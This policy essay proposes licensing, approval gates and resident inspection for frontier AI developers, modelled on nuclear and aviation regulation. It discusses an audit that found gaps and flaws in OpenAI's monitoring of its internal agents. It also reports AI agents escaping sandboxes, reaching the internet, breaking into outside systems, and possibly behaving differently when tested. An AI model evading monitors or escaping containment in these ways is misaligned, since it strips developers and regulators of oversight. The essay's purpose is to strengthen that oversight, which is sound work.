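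Perplexity has serious problems as a legal threshold. Results depend on the test text and how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies' numbers may not be comparable. According to Diario TI, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone or who would check it. A regulator could fix part of this by running every model on the same secret text, but it would still need direct tests of dangerous abilities, which OpenAI also recommends.

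Developers can change their own thresholds too. In August OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. They probably did need revision, but a company that revises a threshold just as its model reaches it can't expect outsiders to accept the new one without checking it.

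Nuclear and aviation regulators keep their numbers out of the law. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection", and the one-in-10,000 figure comes from the NRC. The FAA's regulation uses the phrase "extremely improbable", and the billion-hour figure appears only in its guidance. An AI law could likewise state the duty and let a regulator choose and replace the tests after publishing its reasons. OpenAI seems to want something similar. In September it asked Congress for capability-based rules that can "evolve as the technology does", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

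The law should also specify what happens when test results are inconclusive, which will be common. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra on preliminary evidence, because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. If the law required this approach, a developer would have to treat a model as dangerous until it had good evidence otherwise, and would gain nothing from a weak test.

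## Approving models before training, internal use and release

A safety standard restrains a developer only if somebody has to accept the developer's evidence before the risky work begins. In an approval procedure, the developer submits its evidence with an application and waits while a reviewer checks it. The reviewer then refuses the application or approves it, usually with conditions. This procedure also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that its system is safe enough and fails if the evidence is unclear. When an official wants to order a shutdown, by contrast, the official must show that the system is dangerous.

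### How reactors and aircraft get permission

The NRC approves a nuclear plant's site, construction and operation separately. A company can get a site approved before choosing a reactor, by showing that earthquakes, floods and evacuation routes pose no serious problem. The NRC can then permit construction based on a preliminary design, if the company explains how it will resolve the remaining safety questions. It bases permission to operate on the finished plant. Companies can also apply to build and operate a plant in one step, but they can't load fuel until the NRC confirms that the plant has passed the tests listed in its licence.

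The FAA approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate. It then issues a production certificate if the manufacturer can build aircraft that match the design, and each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a fault appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to correct it. Prototypes have to fly before their design is certified, so the FAA gives them experimental certificates, which don't allow paying passengers.

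| Approval | What the applicant must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site | A plant could operate there safely | 3 years for the newest units at Vogtle, in Georgia |
| Nuclear construction | The planned design can meet the safety rules | 18 months, the limit that a presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to adopt |
| Nuclear operation | The finished plant matches its licence | About 10 years after the licence at Vogtle, nearly all of it construction |
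| Type certificate | The design meets the airworthiness rules | 5 to 9 years for a new aircraft, 3 to 5 for a changed one |
| Production certificate | The factory can reproduce the design | Far less, because the design is already settled |
| Airworthiness certificate | This aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly | Usually days |
| Airworthiness directive | Nothing, because the FAA must find the fault unsafe | 9 days after the first 737 MAX crash |

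The 18-month limit looks achievable. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming, and NRC staff finished their safety review 20 months later. The last row of the table differs from the others because the FAA has to find the danger itself once an aircraft is in service, which is a good reason to ask hard questions earlier.

### Three gates for an AI model

An AI regulator could require approval before a large training run, before the developer's staff use the finished model, and before the developer releases it to outsiders. The regulator would have different evidence available at each stage.

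| Gate | Closest counterpart | What a reviewer can know | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nuclear site and construction permits | Planned computing power, training tasks, sandbox, monitors, protection of the weights, abilities of the previous model | What the new model will be able to do |
| Before internal use | Experimental certificate, fuel loading | The model's abilities and behaviour in isolated tests | How thousands of copies will behave with real accounts and tools |
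| Before release | Type certificate, operating licence | The finished product, its safeguards, its record inside the company | What millions of users will do with it |

Before training there is no model to test, so the reviewer can only approve the training environment and the plan. Even so, a reviewer could have found the misconfigured test environments behind several of the 2026 incidents by trying to reach the internet from inside each one. The approval should also name points during training at which the developer must stop and test a checkpoint, because the model may become too capable for the sandbox to contain partway through. A developer runs too many jobs to seek permission for each one, so it could get a cluster approved for a year, for a stated class of work, and apply separately only for runs above a threshold.

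Approval before internal use is a reviewer's first chance to test the finished model, and the only one before the model gets access to the company's own code and passwords. This approval is the easiest to forget because nothing visible happens at that stage. Staff could start with a few agents and no outside connections, much as a new reactor starts at low power. Approval before release matters most for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, even under a directive.

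Reviewing models only before release would have missed most of the year's serious cases, including the Hugging Face break-in, because they happened during training or testing. Earlier reviews might also have failed, since a reviewer could have believed the sandbox was sound. But the reviewer would have had to ask who was monitoring the runs, and in July OpenAI wasn't monitoring all of them.

### What the American plans would require

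Within about six weeks in June and July 2026, the US government and the heads of three leading developers each backed some form of review before release. The White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, and OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework the same day. Amodei argued for a regime modelled on the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Hassabis later proposed an industry-funded standards body.

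| Plan | Who tests | When | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Federal agencies, with the National Security Agency (NSA) setting the threshold | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model | The order gives no power to stop it |
| Hassabis | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first, later no release in the US |
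| OpenAI | CAISI, the federal testing centre | Before public release, within a legal deadline | The developer publishes the findings and its response, and may still release |
| Amodei | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Before release, with power to act afterwards | The government can block or reverse the release |

None of these plans requires approval before training, but some include oversight of models used inside the companies. Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified assessors would periodically examine powerful models in internal use. Anthropic's framework would require developers to cover their riskiest internal models in a report every six months. Neither measure would have required OpenAI to get approval before it started its July tests.

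The executive order is also narrower than its title suggests. Its threshold concerns only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and participation is voluntary. The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with selected partners. Those partners would get it before the public, so the whole process could take longer than a month. The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House still hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

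Secrecy makes the framework hard to judge and to comply with. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that officials should review powerful models before release and that some of their tests must stay secret. But she points out that export rules have long had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while agencies kept their methods classified. If the framework's thresholds were also public, developers could at least tell whether it covered their models. Her argument seems right, and the government would lose very little by publishing them.

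The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that developers' own staff may use a model only in limited ways during the 30-day review and that open-source models are exempt. If the first detail is accurate, the government has, almost by accident, made full internal use wait until the review ends. The exemption is harder to defend, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

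OpenAI's blueprint makes testing compulsory, but the reviewer can't reject a model based on the results. This is difficult to reconcile with the company's later statement, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which says that federal testing should help prevent harm before it occurs, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. For models that CAISI doesn't finish testing in time, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would be a good amendment, because it keeps the deadline without giving developers an advantage for submitting models when CAISI is busy.

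Amodei's plan comes closest to requiring approval before release, but the framework behind it doesn't clearly make each release wait for an outside evaluator, who would regularly review the developer's latest risk report. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. Under one option, it would also have to go to court for every remedy. This is weaker than the federal power to block a release from the first day that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes.

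Anthropic's draft bill is further from the FAA's approach than the June framework was. Under the June framework, a model that didn't meet high standards could not go on sale. The draft allows a block only for an imminent danger, so a model with unclear test results would go ahead, while an aircraft in the same position would stay grounded. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for a block, and that no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The draft also drops automated AI research, one of four dangers in the June framework, from the dangers that could justify a block. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that this is an early private draft, so the final version may differ.

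Other members of Congress want more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have that power and AI companies to have a duty of care. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes furthest. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). As in nuclear law, the company would bear the burden of proof. But Congress would have to approve each company worth $1 billion or more, which invites lobbying over every vote, and the proposal doesn't define an "AI company".

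Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but President Trump still opposes compulsory rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

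### What the FAA left to Boeing

Whatever law Congress passes, a reviewer will be short of staff and will want to let developers do some of the checking. The FAA has done this for decades and calls it delegation. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can go wrong.

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a change to a design the FAA first approved in 1967. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. About 1,500 Boeing employees could make certification decisions on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The agency kept some of the MAX work at first, then handed most of it to Boeing, including the approval of MCAS.

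In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could act at low speeds and move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor. The FAA group responsible for pilot training didn't know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the group.

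Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, but the company did not tell the FAA.

A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and 189 people died. Nine days later, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

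An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input, and requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

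Congress had a practical reason not to abolish delegation. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner than a new private industry could. It adds that the number of assessments could grow as versions and internal uses multiply, so some delegation is probably unavoidable.

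### Which checks a developer may do for itself

The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that an AI developer should be allowed to do a check itself if the method is well established and an outsider can easily repeat it. The developer should not do the check itself if the feature is new, a mistake could be catastrophic, or the result depends on how people will behave under stress.

| Check | Developer alone? | Reason |
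|---|---|---|
| Standard tests on a minor update | Yes, if outsiders repeat a sample | Anyone with access can rerun them |
| Scanning test machines for open internet connections | Yes, with stored results | The answer is yes or no |
| Whether staff can stop a run in time | No | Boeing's four-second assumption was of this kind |
| Dangerous abilities of a new model | No | A weak test makes the model look harmless |
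| Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test | No | The method is new and disputed |
| Whether a change needs a new review | No | Boeing strengthened MCAS without telling everyone who needed to know |
| Permission to train, use or release | No | The developer loses money by refusing |

Staff who do delegated checks need protection too. A Brackwater engineer who fails a model in the week of its launch will be unpopular, and the person in charge of the launch may also set the engineer's pay. The regulator should approve these engineers by name, talk to them without their managers present, and have a say before the company removes one.

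### Changes to an approved model

An aircraft keeps roughly the same design for decades, while a developer may retrain a model every few weeks and connect it to new tools in between. Requiring full approval for every change would keep the developer applying constantly, but without any new approvals the original one would soon be out of date.

The NRC has a workable rule for deciding which changes need new approval. A nuclear plant's operator can alter equipment without permission unless the change would, for example, create a new kind of accident or increase the likelihood of a known one more than minimally. The operator records its reasoning, which the NRC can inspect. Both company plans include the beginnings of such a test. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions but doesn't specify them. Anthropic's framework would require new published test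 results when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

Giving an agent a new tool would not set off Anthropic's triggers. Suppose Brackwater has approval for agents that read invoices and draft replies, and then lets them make payments. The weights and safeguards haven't changed, but a mistake can now empty a bank account. A rule for AI should therefore cover any change that gives an agent more access, and the reviewer could limit the new test to the added tool. Retraining that only changes the model's tone could go ahead with a written record. More reinforcement learning on hacking tasks should require the full procedure again, starting with approval before training.

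Small changes also add up. If ten updates each raise a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by 2 per cent, the score rises by about 22 per cent in total, although no single update looks important. The developer should compare each new version with the one the reviewer approved, rather than with the previous version.

### Thirty days in a seven-week race

The research group Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many tests. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median top-ranked model held first place for seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about 60 per cent of that time, which seems ruinous for the developer.

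How much a review delay costs a company depends on whether its rivals wait too. Suppose a review takes 30 days, and one company has a model ready on day 0 while a rival finishes a better one on day 49. If only the first company submits to review, it releases on day 30 and leads for 19 days. If both submit, they release on days 30 and 79, and the first company still leads for 49 days. A uniform delay postpones revenue without changing the order of releases or the length of each lead. This is a strong argument against voluntary review, which would give most of a careful company's lead to a rival that skips the review. An exemption for open-source models could have the same effect if those models caught up with the leaders.

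Approving AI models on aircraft timescales would be too slow. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about 37 models would lead the index during a five-year certification. Even a month would leave little time to gather the evidence that some claims need. For example, the claim that a popular service fails no more than once a day would need 3 million test runs without a failure, or 100,000 a day for a month. Computers could complete that many runs, but staff could not read all the transcripts.

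The workload would otherwise be manageable. If six developers each submitted a version every seven weeks, the reviewer would get about 45 a year and have three or four in progress at any time. Starting the review at the earlier gates would also ease the pressure, because a reviewer that had watched a model's training and read the record of its internal use would only have to test the final safeguards in the last 30 days.

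### Whether the Constitution allows a licence

The executive order's refusal to authorise a mandatory licence, which opponents of licensing in the US sometimes cite, only limits how officials read the order. It doesn't bind Congress, which can regulate interstate commerce and has required licences for reactors and aircraft for decades. A president probably couldn't create an AI licence alone, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of such economic importance.

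The most serious objection to requiring approval is free speech. The First Amendment makes courts deeply suspicious of prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before publishing. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that the government couldn't require an export licence for publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court settled the question. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but recognised that the government has more room to regulate what code does.

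Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads weights that way. A model's output to users looks more like speech. The free-speech objection is strongest at release, particularly for a researcher who wants to publish weights for others to study, and weakest at the gate before training, when nobody is publishing anything and the reviewer is examining machines and monitors. The American plans leave out the gates that would be easiest to defend in court.

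If courts treated releasing a model as speech, Congress would have to write a licensing law that met the conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove there that the ban is justified. Anthropic's draft bill would fit those conditions fairly well, but a nuclear-style rule would not, because the applicant bears the burden of proof and can wait years for a decision. Courts are more likely to accept putting that burden on the applicant if the law bases licences on what a model can do, such as break into a power grid, and not on the opinions in its output.

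The Court has also struck down permit rules that leave officials free to refuse anyone they dislike. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism. An official with a secret threshold and no deadline could punish a company in the same way and leave a judge much less evidence. A compulsory version of the August framework would be vulnerable to a challenge under the permit rulings unless the government published the criteria.

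## Inspecting developers between approvals

An approval covers only the system that the reviewer tested, and the developer may change that system within weeks. Even a careful assessment can quickly go out of date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined the risks from agents used inside those companies. About ten weeks after the assessment window closed on March 16, OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Someone has to keep checking developers between approvals, as nuclear regulators do with plants by stationing their own staff there.

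### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began posting resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and each site normally has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch equipment tests and sit in on meetings. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices join them for subjects such as fire protection. The plant's owner must give the inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. An AI law could easily copy this rule by letting inspectors open a training run's logs without alerting the team that runs it.

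The NRC grades the problems its inspectors find by colour. A green problem raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, and a red one raises it by more than one in 10,000, with white and yellow in between. The plant's owner fixes green problems itself. More serious or repeated problems bring extra inspections and meetings with more senior officials, and in the worst cases the plant has to shut down. In 2011 the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama got a red finding for a cooling valve that may have been stuck for over a year, and the NRC inspected the plant much more heavily afterwards.

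An AI regulator can't calculate those probabilities, but it could grade findings by what happened. Suppose inspectors learn that Brackwater ran 40 jobs over a weekend without a monitor. If the agents did nothing wrong, Brackwater repairs the fault and records it. If jobs run without a monitor again a month later, the inspectors examine why the first repair failed. If an agent got into an outsider's system while unmonitored, the regulator could suspend the cluster's approval.

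Resident inspectors can still miss things. The NRC had them at Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

### Peer reviews and insurers

The plants' owners also inspect each other. About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some team members are engineers on loan from other companies, who take what they learn back to their employers. The institute's confidential grades work partly through embarrassment, because chief executives hear them in front of their peers. In early 1988, while Peach Bottom was still shut down after operators had slept on duty, the institute told the owner's board that senior management was to blame. The company's chairman and president soon left.

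Lending engineers for peer review is harder for AI developers, which compete much more directly than power companies do. Few would let a rival's engineer read the code for a training run. Peer review could still work for subjects that involve fewer secrets, such as shutdown drills.

Nuclear insurers inspect plants because their own money is at stake. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant buys $500 million of private liability cover from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, roughly $15 billion in all. This addresses a problem that aashishreddy explains in a short Substack essay. Once a possible accident would cost more than a company is worth, spending more on safety no longer reduces the company's expected losses. Shared liability gives each owner a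 reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The insurers send their own engineers to look for hazards, and can adjust premiums faster than a regulator can rewrite its rules.

The act also caps what the owners pay, which further weakens the incentive. According to the essay, insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to price from, and a victim may struggle to prove that a model caused harm through several intermediate steps. The pool would also be small. Six developers paying $158 million each would raise $948 million, less than the $1 billion in damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under New York's law. Insurers could start with smaller events, such as break-ins at other companies, because those happen often enough to price.

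### Continuous supervision

Bank regulators rely less on being on site. Some keep staff at the banks permanently, but British regulators mostly work from their own offices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank groups. Large banks send their supervisors some figures daily, and supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings. Bankers have to conduct business on company phones and accounts so that supervisors can read the messages later.

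The case for supervising AI developers this way is strong. A company can learn to satisfy a fixed questionnaire, but it is much harder to prepare for an inspector who may ask for anything. A team that has followed one developer for two years would also notice that a monitor has disappeared from a diagram, or that an engineer who used to answer questions no longer comes to meetings. Such teams are expensive, but few would be needed because there are only a few frontier developers. Inspectors can read most of the evidence remotely because it is in logs and code, whereas a reactor has to be inspected in person. The main exception is work on the model's weights, which should stay on the developer's premises.

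Inspectors need the power to get problems fixed, as well as information about them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, and had not forced it to fix them. So each finding needs a deadline, and inspectors need the backing of an official who can stop the work. Regulatory capture is also a greater danger with supervision than with published rules, because supervisors have a lot of discretion and use much of it in private.

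### METR's audit of OpenAI's monitoring

The best public example of a close look at a frontier developer's controls is a three-week exercise that began on July 21, 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine how much of its agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle subvert the monitoring. The two could read OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave the company a 61-page report.

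METR estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, so 6 to 25 per cent would have gone unchecked even if the monitoring had worked perfectly. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that "eligible" means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. The estimate excludes agents on a separate research service, whose size METR couldn't determine, and the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

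For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2 per cent of internal traffic was eligible. But the monitor skipped one type of event, which METR thinks left about 10 per cent of this eligible traffic unwatched from May to July. OpenAI's staff had found the gap before the visitors arrived and fixed it during the exercise. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had said in March that less than 0.1 per cent of its coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. The two figures cover different periods and may not measure quite the same thing, but anyone relying on the March figure in June would have been badly misled about how much traffic the monitor missed.

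The monitor appeared to fail on fewer than 0.2 per cent of requests and, with minor exceptions, saw everything the agents saw. But the researchers also found several new flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR's visit was over, so it hasn't checked the patches. A resident inspector could have done so the following week.

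In an earlier exercise of this kind, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reported several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

### The September pledges

On September 12, Amodei pledged to put embedded evaluators inside Anthropic. These are outside assessors who work within a developer and have continuing access to its systems. Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for such access: many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model itself, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment.

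OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16. The table combines the company's announcement with the assessors' own accounts.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then probably the monitors again | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
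| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings | Training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

This is real access, and no law required OpenAI to give it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo can see unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, among other things. But the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo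 must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi thinks people should welcome the programme and also make clear that it doesn't keep Altman's promise, which seems right.

Anthropic has published less about its arrangements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that the company had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator but was still working out Faculty's access. METR has separately spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. It concluded in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

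Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In the US, Illinois's SB 315 would require independent audits of large frontier developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and allow anyone to report their misconduct. The two approaches complement each other, since a duty to hire an auditor does little good if nobody checks the auditors. However, an audit of last year's systems would not replace having someone who can examine the current ones.

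### What an inspector needs to see

| Area | What the inspector can open | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | A register of current and planned runs, with each one's safety case, checkpoints and monitoring coverage | Daily feed |
| Internal use | Every group of agents, its tools and permissions, and the share of its work that no monitor sees | Daily feed |
| Security | Records of who opened the weights, attacks on the sandboxes, shutdown drills | Monthly, and sometimes unannounced |
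| Incident logs | All severity levels, including near-misses and false alarms | Weekly |
| Staff concerns | Internal complaints and what became of them, private interviews | Whenever staff ask |

Inspectors should start with the register of runs, because they can't ask about a run they don't know about. They should also compare the register with the clusters' electricity and computing use. If it accounts for only 80 per cent of the computing power used, the developer has to explain the rest.

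Complete incident logs would let inspectors settle some public arguments. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents in mid-October. A month later, according to ITPro, California's attorney general sued the company and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state and the company may be counting different things. An inspector with the full log could work out which count is more reasonable.

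### Staff who report concerns

Employees often know about a problem before any inspector does. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three safety staff in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, that would damage the embedded programme whatever the reason for the dismissals.

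OpenAI has a written policy on raising concerns, with sections on AI safety, external reporting and protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 also legally protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list private evaluators, such as METR, among the protected recipients, so an engineer who tells METR about an unmonitored run may be taking a bigger risk than one who tells the attorney general.

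Nuclear workers have broader protection. They can take a safety concern straight to the NRC, and if their employer punishes them, they have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an independent group to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. An AI law should protect anyone at a developer, including contractors, who speaks to an inspector or an authorised evaluator.

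### What a small inspectorate would cost

Suppose the US had six frontier developers and assigned 15 inspectors to each. Each team would have five AI engineers at $1 million a year each, the figure Thomas uses, and ten security specialists and investigators at $300,000 each, including overheads. All the numbers except Thomas's are rough guesses.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 30 AI engineers at $1 million | $30 million |
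| 60 other inspectors at $300,000 | $18 million |
| 30 lawyers, analysts and managers at headquarters, at $300,000 | $9 million |
| Computing power for tests | $20 million |
| Secure offices, equipment and travel | $8 million |
| **Total** | **$85 million** |

This comes to about $14 million per developer, slightly less than the NRC charges a plant with three reactors. If every inspector cost $1 million, the total would rise to $127 million. The cost looks manageable, but 30 such engineers are hard to find at any salary.

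Fifteen inspectors can't read every transcript. At 1,800 hours a year each, they would have 27,000 hours, and if they spent a quarter of that on transcripts, at half an hour apiece, they could read 13,500. Anthropic had three break-ins across 141,000 test runs. If each took place in a single run, inspectors who read 13,500 runs at random would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding any of them. They would do better to plant fake break-ins in the logs and check whether the developer's own search finds them.

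### How inspection fails

A developer can refuse access, or grant so little that the inspector never sees the problem. In the current pilots, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is probably the best a private evaluator can do. A public inspector should have a legal right to the same access as an employee, as inspectors at nuclear plants do, and the regulator should be able to suspend a run if the developer won't let the inspector see its logs.

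Confidentiality terms can keep a report's most important findings from readers. OpenAI could remove anything it judged sensitive from METR's monitoring report, and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. Apollo has better terms because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company, where several of this year's incidents began. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can see METR's conclusion that nothing it observed would prevent further acceleration, but they can't check the reasoning.

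Some of those redactions may be justified, so the full report should go to a regulator who can overrule the ones that aren't. OpenAI's pilot sends Transluce's full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending them only to the managers under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants to be invited back a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, helps but leaves the evaluator dependent on donors. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Zvi cites, OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion. Zvi also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job. If a public agency assigned and paid the evaluators, most of this conflict of interest would disappear.

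Even inspectors with secure public pay can become too close to the company they inspect. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required checks for cracks. The FAA official who supervised the airline's maintenance was friendly with a former FAA inspector who now worked for Southwest, and he let the airline keep flying the planes while it caught up on the checks. Two of his colleagues took the matter to Congress, which later barred inspectors, for two years after leaving the FAA, from representing an airline they had overseen in its dealings with the agency.

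To keep resident inspectors from becoming too lenient, the NRC rotates them, normally after at most seven years at one plant. Seven years is far too long in AI, but moving everyone annually would lose the knowledge that makes a dedicated team useful. A regulator could move a third of each team every year. It could also send one group to ask all six developers the same question, such as how much training goes unmonitored, to help identify any team that had become too lenient.

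The last danger is that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that developers fear this, and that the measures under discussion include barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company staff watch them work. The bar is reasonable, but having staff watch would make employees reluctant to talk, which is also why the NRC doesn't let a plant announce that its inspectors are there. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood's researchers had escorts too, but also that they worked only on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Keeping the devices on site protects the secrets without anyone listening in. Federal inspectors could also go to prison for disclosing trade secrets, which should reassure companies more than a contract with a small non-profit does.

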